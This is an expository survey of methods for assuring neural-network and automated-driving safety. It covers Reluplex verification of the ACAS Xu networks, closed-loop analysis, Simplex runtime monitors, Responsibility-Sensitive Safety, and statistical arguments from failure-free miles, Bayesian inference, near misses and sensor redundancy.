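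*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers work out the advisories in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the two aircraft, the advisories available in each state, and the probabilities of what happens next. They assign a large penalty to collisions and a small one to unnecessary alerts. An algorithm called dynamic programming then gives every advisory in every state a score, roughly the total penalty expected from that moment on. In flight, the system looks up the current state in the resulting table and picks the advisory with the lowest score.

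For ACAS Xu, a state consists of seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

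The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for existing avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), they performed as well as the table in simulation. But because a network accepts any real numbers as inputs, engineers can't check it entry by entry as they can a table, and it could behave unexpectedly between the points they have checked.

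### A theorem about vertical advisories

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved in 2015 that a model of the vertical version avoids collisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in roughly this form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

Here L describes the states in which the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart without a further advisory, and "init" contains a few starting conditions. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then accelerates up or down, and both aircraft move. According to the theorem, if the encounter starts in L, no sequence of such rounds leads to a collision ("nocol").

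*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every logical step. The proof covers only systems whose advisories pass the test, so engineers still have to compare the real table with L. It also assumes a limit on the pilot's reaction time and correct aircraft positions, so it doesn't cover sensor errors. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), which came after this proof, relaxes the assumptions about the intruder. It models the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion.

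### Reluplex and the 45 networks

Jeannin's theorem is about motion and treats the choice of advisory as a simple test. Katz and colleagues analysed the neural networks that choose the advisory. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up weighted values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If engineers knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units.

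Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") avoids checking most of these cases. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the stated set for which the property fails, and temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input. For example, a small network might have an input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. To find out whether the output can reach 0.5, Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The first unit's output must then also be 0.5, which doesn't match its input of zero. The algorithm fixes this by raising the unit's input, x, to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so the output can reach 0.5, and Reluplex has shown this without considering the two cases of either unit separately.

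Sometimes these repairs repeat in a loop, so after five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two branches. In one, the unit is active and its output equals its input; in the other, it is inactive and its output is zero. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the limits on the remaining values often determined whether each of the other units was active or inactive.

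They tested ten properties. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Let d be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading in radians, v and w the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second, and s the score of an advisory. In symbols, the property is:

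for all d, θ, ψ, v, w: if 1500 ≤ d ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

| | Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
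| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Held |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |
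| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Held |

Properties 2 and 8 failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable after all, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. A failed property can therefore mean that either the network or the property is wrong.

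A property that holds may also matter less for safety than it seems to. Property 3 covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. No tested network classifies this situation as clear of conflict, which is reassuring, but by then hardly any advisory could help.

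### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns one calculation by one network. In flight, the system calculates a new advisory every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the next inputs. Analyzing this whole cycle is called closed-loop verification. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted it for the same 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made generous assumptions: sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

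The researchers worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this, going back one second at a time. If a chain reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks.

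The search usually found such encounters in less than a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the collision avoidance system. A third collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, at the point where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the switch.

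When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about half an hour. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs. It would carry over to a real aircraft if the aircraft also rounded its inputs before running the networks, which they suggest as a possible route to certification. They checked for collisions only once a second, so at the highest speeds allowed, two aircraft flying head-on could come within 500 feet of each other and separate again between checks. They describe how to extend the method to continuous time.

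Random simulation would have missed much of this. In Bak and Tran's 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the fastest aircraft to end in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while their search found a case at 882 feet per second. These results show that proving sensible properties of single networks, such as property 3, does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. They do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

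### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. It needed about 110 hours of computing to settle property 1 for 41 networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, still includes the ACAS Xu properties but allows less than two minutes for each network and property. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

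The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on what each layer can output, and splits the problem into cases only where these bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. However, the people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty and time limits, so a car maker cannot infer from this result how likely a verifier is to settle problems about its own network.

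The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, though some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind many recent vision systems, are harder to verify. One set of problems used two vision transformers that its proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and these classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Other sets included larger networks with vision transformers but allowed only four or five inputs to vary. An object detector took images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its proposers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

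Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image never change its classification. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but the networks become less accurate. One network trained this way correctly classified 57 per cent of a standard set of small photographs, and verifiers could prove robustness for 35 per cent, against changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Such a proof also gives little assurance about a child in an unusual coat, since that is a different picture rather than a slightly altered one.

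It is hard to do better because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so the set is easy to state, but only because another component has already worked out where the intruder is. The proof covers only the deciding step in the loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Some competition problems try to include the camera by attaching a second network that generates road images from a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings. A verifier can then check that the first network recovers the right distance from every generated image. The guarantee extends to real streets only as far as the generated images resemble them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic pipelines with learned components as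 out of reach.

Another problem is that the proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex itself because exact arithmetic was too slow. They monitored the error but could not guarantee that every result was correct. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 tightened their rules because rounding can make a counterexample close to the boundary valid on one computer and invalid on another.

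Verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and an unfinished newcomer did it 955 times. The program in second place, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI model write it over two months. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks would matter for approval because aviation authorities require high assurance for safety-critical functions on aircraft, including those that use machine learning.

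### Runtime monitors and the Simplex pattern

If engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, they can add a simpler controller that can override it. They have used an arrangement called the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex) since the 1990s. The complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a safety controller is ready to take over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the safety controller as certified in advance to keep the system within a defined safe region.

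In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command, and a runtime monitor checks whether the system is about to leave the region from which the safety controller could still rescue it. The decision logic lets the command through unless the system is about to leave that region, in which case it switches to the safety controller, which then controls the brakes or the wings. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

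The timing of the switch is the hard part. Suppose a van drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its safety controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor runs every tenth of a second and the brakes take another two tenths to respond, the van covers up to 6 more metres before braking starts. The monitor has to switch at least 46 metres from the obstacle, but if it switches at 100 metres, the van will repeatedly brake for obstacles it could easily have steered around.

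Other vehicles complicate the calculation because they move. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor repeatedly calculates every position its own car could reach in the near future and every position the other vehicles could reach. It switches if the two sets overlap. This works only if the other vehicles stay within the speed and acceleration limits that the calculation assumes.

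An autonomous system can also be made safe without a certified safety controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, and proves that the whole system is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

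All these versions depend on what the monitor can perceive. If the monitor relies on the same camera as the complex controller, neither can detect a child whom the camera misses. The monitor therefore needs sensors that fail independently, which may also reduce the test mileage needed. The pattern also requires a safe state to switch to, and while a van can usually stop, an aircraft has to keep flying.

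### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Monitors for cars need a rule for what counts as dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one such set of rules at the company Mobileye, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

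Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The rear car takes t seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

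Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

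*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that it prevents collisions between cars driving one behind the other. The proof also applies to the code that the method generates from the model, which avoids a common problem where a proof covers the model but not the software that runs.

The guarantee still depends on how the front car behaves. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly instead of braking over 25 metres, the rear car, 40.4 metres behind, would hit it at about 50 km/h under the same worst-case assumptions. RSS also can't prevent another vehicle from hitting a car that follows its rules from behind. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the claim is that the rules would eliminate accidents if all cars followed them, which human drivers will not do.

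The values for braking and response time can't be derived mathematically either. If regulators assume that cars in front may brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, every gap in the example grows by 5 metres, which makes human drivers more likely to cut in. The car also has to measure the gap and both speeds correctly, and detect the condition of its own brakes and tyres. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of almost 59 metres, but it will keep to 40 if it hasn't detected the reduction.

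## Statistical testing: learned components and failure-free miles

The proofs about collision avoidance and following distances start from positions and speeds that another component has measured. When that component is a neural network reading camera images, developers mostly judge its reliability by counting its errors on test images. For a whole car, they count kilometres and collisions. The calculations are short, and most of the disagreement is about their assumptions, especially that failures are independent.

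### From a hazard to a detection rate

An error count helps with safety only if someone has worked out which errors matter and how many are tolerable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's procedure for this. The procedure has six stages, each with a template for the corresponding part of the safety case. According to Borg and colleagues, the stages produce 34 pieces of documented evidence.

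A car approaching a pedestrian crossing may fail to brake for someone there, and the detector contributes to this hazard if it misses the person or puts them in the wrong place. Engineers first write a requirement that does not mention machine learning: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. They then translate this into quantities they can measure on a trained model. In the guidance's examples, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person, and the model must identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements add that it must do so whatever the person's pose and in every lighting condition it will meet.

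The measures have to reflect how dangerous errors are as well as how often they occur. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70, but an accuracy score counts each as one mistake.

Developers next specify the data. The images must be relevant (taken from the height at which the car carries its camera), complete (covering sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and street lamps), accurately labelled and balanced. The guidance illustrates the need for balance with DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. The model's reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were male, so it might do much worse for women. Developers split the data into three sets, two for building the model and one for verifying it afterwards.

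ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, takes a similar approach in extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), some of them at BMW, object that the specification assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. ISO 21448 calls for this breakdown but is vague about how to do it. AMLAS does not explain it either, because it takes acceptable risk targets as an input, and its figure of 0.93 is only an illustration.

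Here is a rough version of the missing calculation, with invented numbers. A regulator accepts one collision with an undetected pedestrian per 100 million kilometres. Once every 10,000 kilometres, someone steps out whom the car will hit unless it brakes. The detector may then fail in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters, which means a success rate of at least 99.99 per cent.

An accuracy of 0.93 per image might still be enough, because a camera takes many images of each pedestrian. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7 per cent of the time would miss the same person in five successive images about once in 600,000 tries. But if the detector misses someone in a dark coat in one image, it will probably miss them again a fraction of a second later. In the worst case, a detector with the same accuracy of 0.93 finds the same 93 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and never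 finds the other seven.

### How doubts about the data change a test score

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that some uncertainty about the safety of AI-based autonomous systems is unavoidable, because the systems and their surroundings are so complex. To put numbers on doubts about test results, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use Subjective Logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, give the basic formulas. If a component has passed r tests and failed s, then:

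belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose a pedestrian detector must succeed in 99 per cent of cases and passes 19,900 of 20,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. Uncertainty is 1 before any tests and falls to 0.0001 after these, so the sample is easily large enough. But this uncertainty depends only on the number of tests. It does not account for incorrect labels or for tests that are not typical of real use.

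The developers check 500 labels and find 498 correct. If that proportion holds, about 80 of the 20,000 labels are wrong. A wrong label can hide a failure, since a detector is marked correct if it and the person who labelled the image both miss the same half-hidden child. If all 80 hid failures, the real number of failures would be 180 and the pass rate 99.1 per cent. The tests may also differ from real driving. If 5 per cent of real cases occur in heavy rain, which the tests left out, and the detector succeeds in only 95 per cent of those, its overall rate falls to 98.9 per cent. Expected failures per 10,000 cases have then risen from 50 to about 110, and a detector that appeared to pass no longer does. Herd and colleagues also calculate a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that the true rate probably exceeds, which would be lower still.

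Errors in labels can have large effects. The AMLAS guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which a model for reading retinal images made 30 per cent fewer errors after a change in the labels alone. Three specialists first settled each label by majority vote, then later resolved their disagreements by adjudication.

More testing of the same kind cannot remove these doubts. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give an uncertainty of 0.0008, which the researchers increased because they knew too little about the quality of the data set. The size of the increase is a matter of judgement. Reviewers can dispute that judgement because the method makes it visible, but the final percentage is no more objective than the judgement.

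Conditions on the road may also differ from those in the test. Herd and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs, and it detected 98 per cent of the signs that warn of construction sites. That figure holds only while the camera works normally, so their argument also includes a mechanism that should notice a faulty camera and switch the function off. In an invented example where the camera works normally 95 per cent of the time and the mechanism catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases, the chance of a safe response is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 96.1 per cent. A perfect sign detector would raise this only to 98 per cent.

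All of these calculations need a component whose output someone can compare with a label. In end-to-end learned driving, developers train a network to turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands. The network may not output a box around each pedestrian, in which case nobody can count missed pedestrians or tell whether a collision came from a detection error or a bad decision. Some end-to-end systems produce detections as a by-product, but the network may steer by other internal signals, so a good detection score may be weak evidence of good driving. Developers can still test the steering in chosen situations, but they can't derive a tolerable number of detection errors from a tolerable number of collisions, so they have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

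### The failure-free distance

Testing the whole car avoids having to divide the risk among its components. The tester picks a maximum acceptable collision rate, r per kilometre, and asks how far the car must drive without a collision to show that its rate is lower. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate r, the number in n kilometres follows a Poisson distribution with mean rn, and the probability of no collisions is e^(−rn).

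A car that is exactly as bad as the limit has this probability of passing by luck, and a worse car has a smaller one. For a confidence level C, the tester wants the chance of a lucky pass to be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

n = −ln(1 − C)/r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures that the limit allows. If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, the required distance is about 11.5 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h would cover it in about four months. If they have one collision, they need about 18.3 million kilometres in total to support the same claim.

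The formula also works for hours and encounters. Werling and colleagues mention a lane-keeping aid that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because an attentive driver can correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure would confirm this rate. The pedestrian detector, which is allowed to fail once in 10,000 encounters, needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Collecting that many in ordinary traffic would take 300 million kilometres of driving, so developers stage or simulate them.

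Deaths are so rare that showing an autonomous car matches the human death rate takes an impractical amount of driving. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, used American figures for 2013, when there were 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula, showing that the cars match the injury rate takes about 6.3 million failure-free kilometres, or two months for the hundred cars, while the death rate takes 442 million kilometres, or twelve and a half years.

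Most developers want to show that their cars are better than human drivers, which takes even longer. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the test has to distinguish two similar rates, and both counts vary by chance. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* reports Kalra and Paddock's result as 8 billion kilometres at 95 per cent confidence, or about 225 years for a hundred cars. The usual approximation for this calculation is:

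n = a × (1.645/(h − a))²

where h is the human death rate and a the automated one. The small difference h − a is squared in the denominator, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Even after 8 billion kilometres, the fleet would pass only about half the time, because chance raises its observed death rate as often as it lowers it. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the same approximation gives about 18 billion kilometres.

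Other published figures differ from RAND's because they assume different improvements in safety. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, both for improvements much larger than RAND's 20 per cent. The paper criticises all three estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes an exact method for between zero and ten fatal crashes. Better statistics may shorten the required distance somewhat, but the rarity of deaths limits how much they can help.

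The assumption of a constant rate also needs checking. Suppose a car is ten times as likely to crash per kilometre at night as by day. If 5 per cent of the test kilometres but 30 per cent of those in service are at night, the crash rate in service will be about two and a half times the rate in the test. The tester can reduce this error by matching the test to the operational design domain, at least for conditions that someone has thought to record.

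### Why a software change weakens the evidence

Developers would not leave a car's software unchanged for twelve years. The failure-free distance is direct evidence only about the version that drove it, since an update may introduce a fault that the earlier driving could not have revealed. Developers can reuse the old evidence only if they have separate reasons to believe that the new version is no worse. With conventional software, they can sometimes show that a change affects only one function. But retraining a network can alter its response to any image, so an update that improves detection at dusk may make it worse in fog. Berk (2018) lists modelling such updates as an unsolved problem.

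Developers can still use some of the evidence from the old version if they can quantify their doubt. If they are 95 per cent sure that the old version meets the limit and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new one meets it. After several such updates, little of this confidence is left.

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty with aircraft software long before driverless cars. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how well a record of failure-free operation predicts future reliability. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the outset, a system that has run for n hours without failure has an n/(n + m) chance of running for another m hours without failure. After a failure-free year, the chance of a second is only 50 per cent, but the chance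 of another failure-free month is about 92 per cent. This is an argument for introducing a system gradually, with each stage short compared with the failure-free operation before it.

In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. A typical limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, a thousand copies of the system would have to run without failure for about 340 years to demonstrate this. Airliners fly safely and regulators certify them, so confidence in aircraft software must come partly from other evidence, such as the quality of the design and development process.

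### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others have developed, adds that other evidence to the test record. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates them all as results come in. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed starting point. The conservative method needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, and fills in the rest of the starting probabilities in the way least favourable to the system.

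For example, an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road testing, that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a tenth of the human rate R. This confidence comes from the design, the component tests and the development process. The assessor has no view on the remaining 10 per cent. The least favourable possibility is that the good cars only just reach a tenth of R, and that the bad ones are only just worse than R, since such cars are the hardest to expose by testing. After n kilometres without a fatal crash, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers becomes:

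0.9e^(−0.1Rn) / (0.9e^(−0.1Rn) + 0.1e^(−Rn))

This reaches 95 per cent when Rn is about 0.83. At the American death rate, that is 123 million kilometres instead of 442 million. The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who begins only 50 per cent sure needs 483 million kilometres, more than the simple formula requires.

The method therefore shifts much of the dispute to the source of the 90 per cent. For a learned component without a long history of similar systems, nobody has a good way to check this figure. If test drives have already contributed to the initial confidence, the assessor must not count the same kilometres again as new evidence. The calculation also still assumes that fatal crashes occur independently and at a constant rate. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises many Bayesian methods for assuming a single failure probability for all situations, and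 proposes estimates that vary with the situation.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Cars come close to crashing far more often than they crash, and researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate from these near misses how often crashes happen. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Researchers first measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for instance by the shortest time to collision, which is the time until impact if both road users had kept their course and speed. This time is zero in a collision. They then keep only the encounters below some threshold, fit a curve to them, and extend it to zero.

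For sufficiently extreme values, the theory predicts a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distributions. In the simplest of these, the probability that a near miss with a threshold of u seconds turns into a collision is e^(−u/σ), where σ describes how quickly closer encounters become rarer. If a car has one encounter below 1.5 seconds every 1,000 kilometres, and σ is 0.15 seconds, then about one near miss in 22,000 is a collision. This gives an estimate of one collision per 22 million kilometres, far sooner than waiting for collisions would.

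If σ is 0.2 seconds instead, the estimated rate is one collision per 1.8 million kilometres, twelve times as high. After 30,000 kilometres and about thirty near misses, the researchers could hardly tell the two values apart. More driving would reduce this statistical error, but they would still be extending the curve into a range where they have few or no observations.

The method normally treats near misses as independent. Ten close approaches in one traffic jam may be a single event, so researchers have to group them or correct for their dependence. The method also makes a more serious assumption, that collisions are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible if a car brakes slightly too late for merging traffic, since sooner or later it will brake much too late. It is less plausible if the detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake at all.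 Near misses in which the car braked well are almost no help in estimating how often this will happen.

### Redundancy and BMW's factor of 100

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a car's safety through test driving alone. They propose designing the car so that several components must fail together before anyone gets hurt, and then testing each component separately. They describe this as the framework behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. Their numerical example is deliberately simplified.

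A car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and a radar. It brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian, so one sensor's miss or false alarm cannot on its own determine whether the car brakes. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one, and the third misses two. A sensor with no misses so far may still miss a pedestrian in the next 1,000 encounters, so Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

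The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. For independent failures with probabilities p, q and s, the chance of this is:

pq + ps + qs − 2pqs

The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 91,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the braking system as a whole, the developers would need about 100,000 encounters in which the car always stopped. They need only 1,000 if they count each sensor's misses separately.

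All of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this only for a first analysis, because the sensors work on different physical principles. Their full framework also examines dependent failures. There is good reason to doubt the assumption, because heavy spray can affect both a camera and a lidar, and a person partly hidden behind a parked car is harder for every sensor to detect. If the developers trained the software for all three sensors on the same scenes, with the same gaps, it may also make the same mistakes for each sensor.

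A common cause of failure can make the estimate far too low, even if it is rare. If spray makes the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian once in 5,000 encounters, the car fails at least 18 times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because there is an 82 per cent chance that it would include no such case. To show directly that joint failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters, the developers would need about 300,000 encounters without one, which is the kind of large test they wanted to avoid.

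Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several independently written versions of a program side by side. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring a very low failure rate directly. A sensor that uses light and one that uses radio waves probably have less in common than two programs written to the same specification. Engineers can also look for shared causes of failure by deliberately testing in spray, in low sun and with partly hidden pedestrians. Such tests make it more credible that the sensors fail independently, but only for the causes that somebody has thought of.

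## Simulation and reconstructed crashes

Dangerous conditions are rare on the road and waiting for them takes too long, so engineers have to create them. For example, they create heavy spray to test whether a camera and a lidar miss the same pedestrian. In a simulator, they can create whole encounters, such as another car cutting in, and repeat them thousands of times at many speeds and distances without endangering anyone. However, a simulated collision is evidence about the road only if the simulator resembles the road in the respects that caused the collision.

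### Scenarios, pass criteria and coverage

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) illustrates with a cut-in. A functional scenario describes the event in words, in this case that a car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car. A logical scenario lists the variables and gives each a range. The automated car might drive at 20 to 30 metres per second, the gap might be 5 to 50 metres, and the other car might be up to 10 metres per second slower. A concrete scenario fixes a value for each variable, such as a speed of 25 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 5 metres per second, and can then run in a simulator.

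Each logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers take a sample. A grid with ten values per variable has 1,000 points for three variables but ten billion for ten. Testers can instead sample at random. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a logical scenario may include probability distributions and relations between variables. Without such relations, many samples would be combinations that rarely occur in traffic. Testing a thousand nearly identical cut-ins also adds little to testing one. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) proposes ways to measure how diverse a set of trajectories is.

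Some collisions are unavoidable, so testers can ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision, rather than just whether one occurred. For example, if the car ahead is 6 metres away and travelling 10 metres per second slower, a car that instantly braked at 8 metres per second squared would still need to close the gap by 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres before matching its speed. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compares its system with a model of a good human driver. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the tests for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

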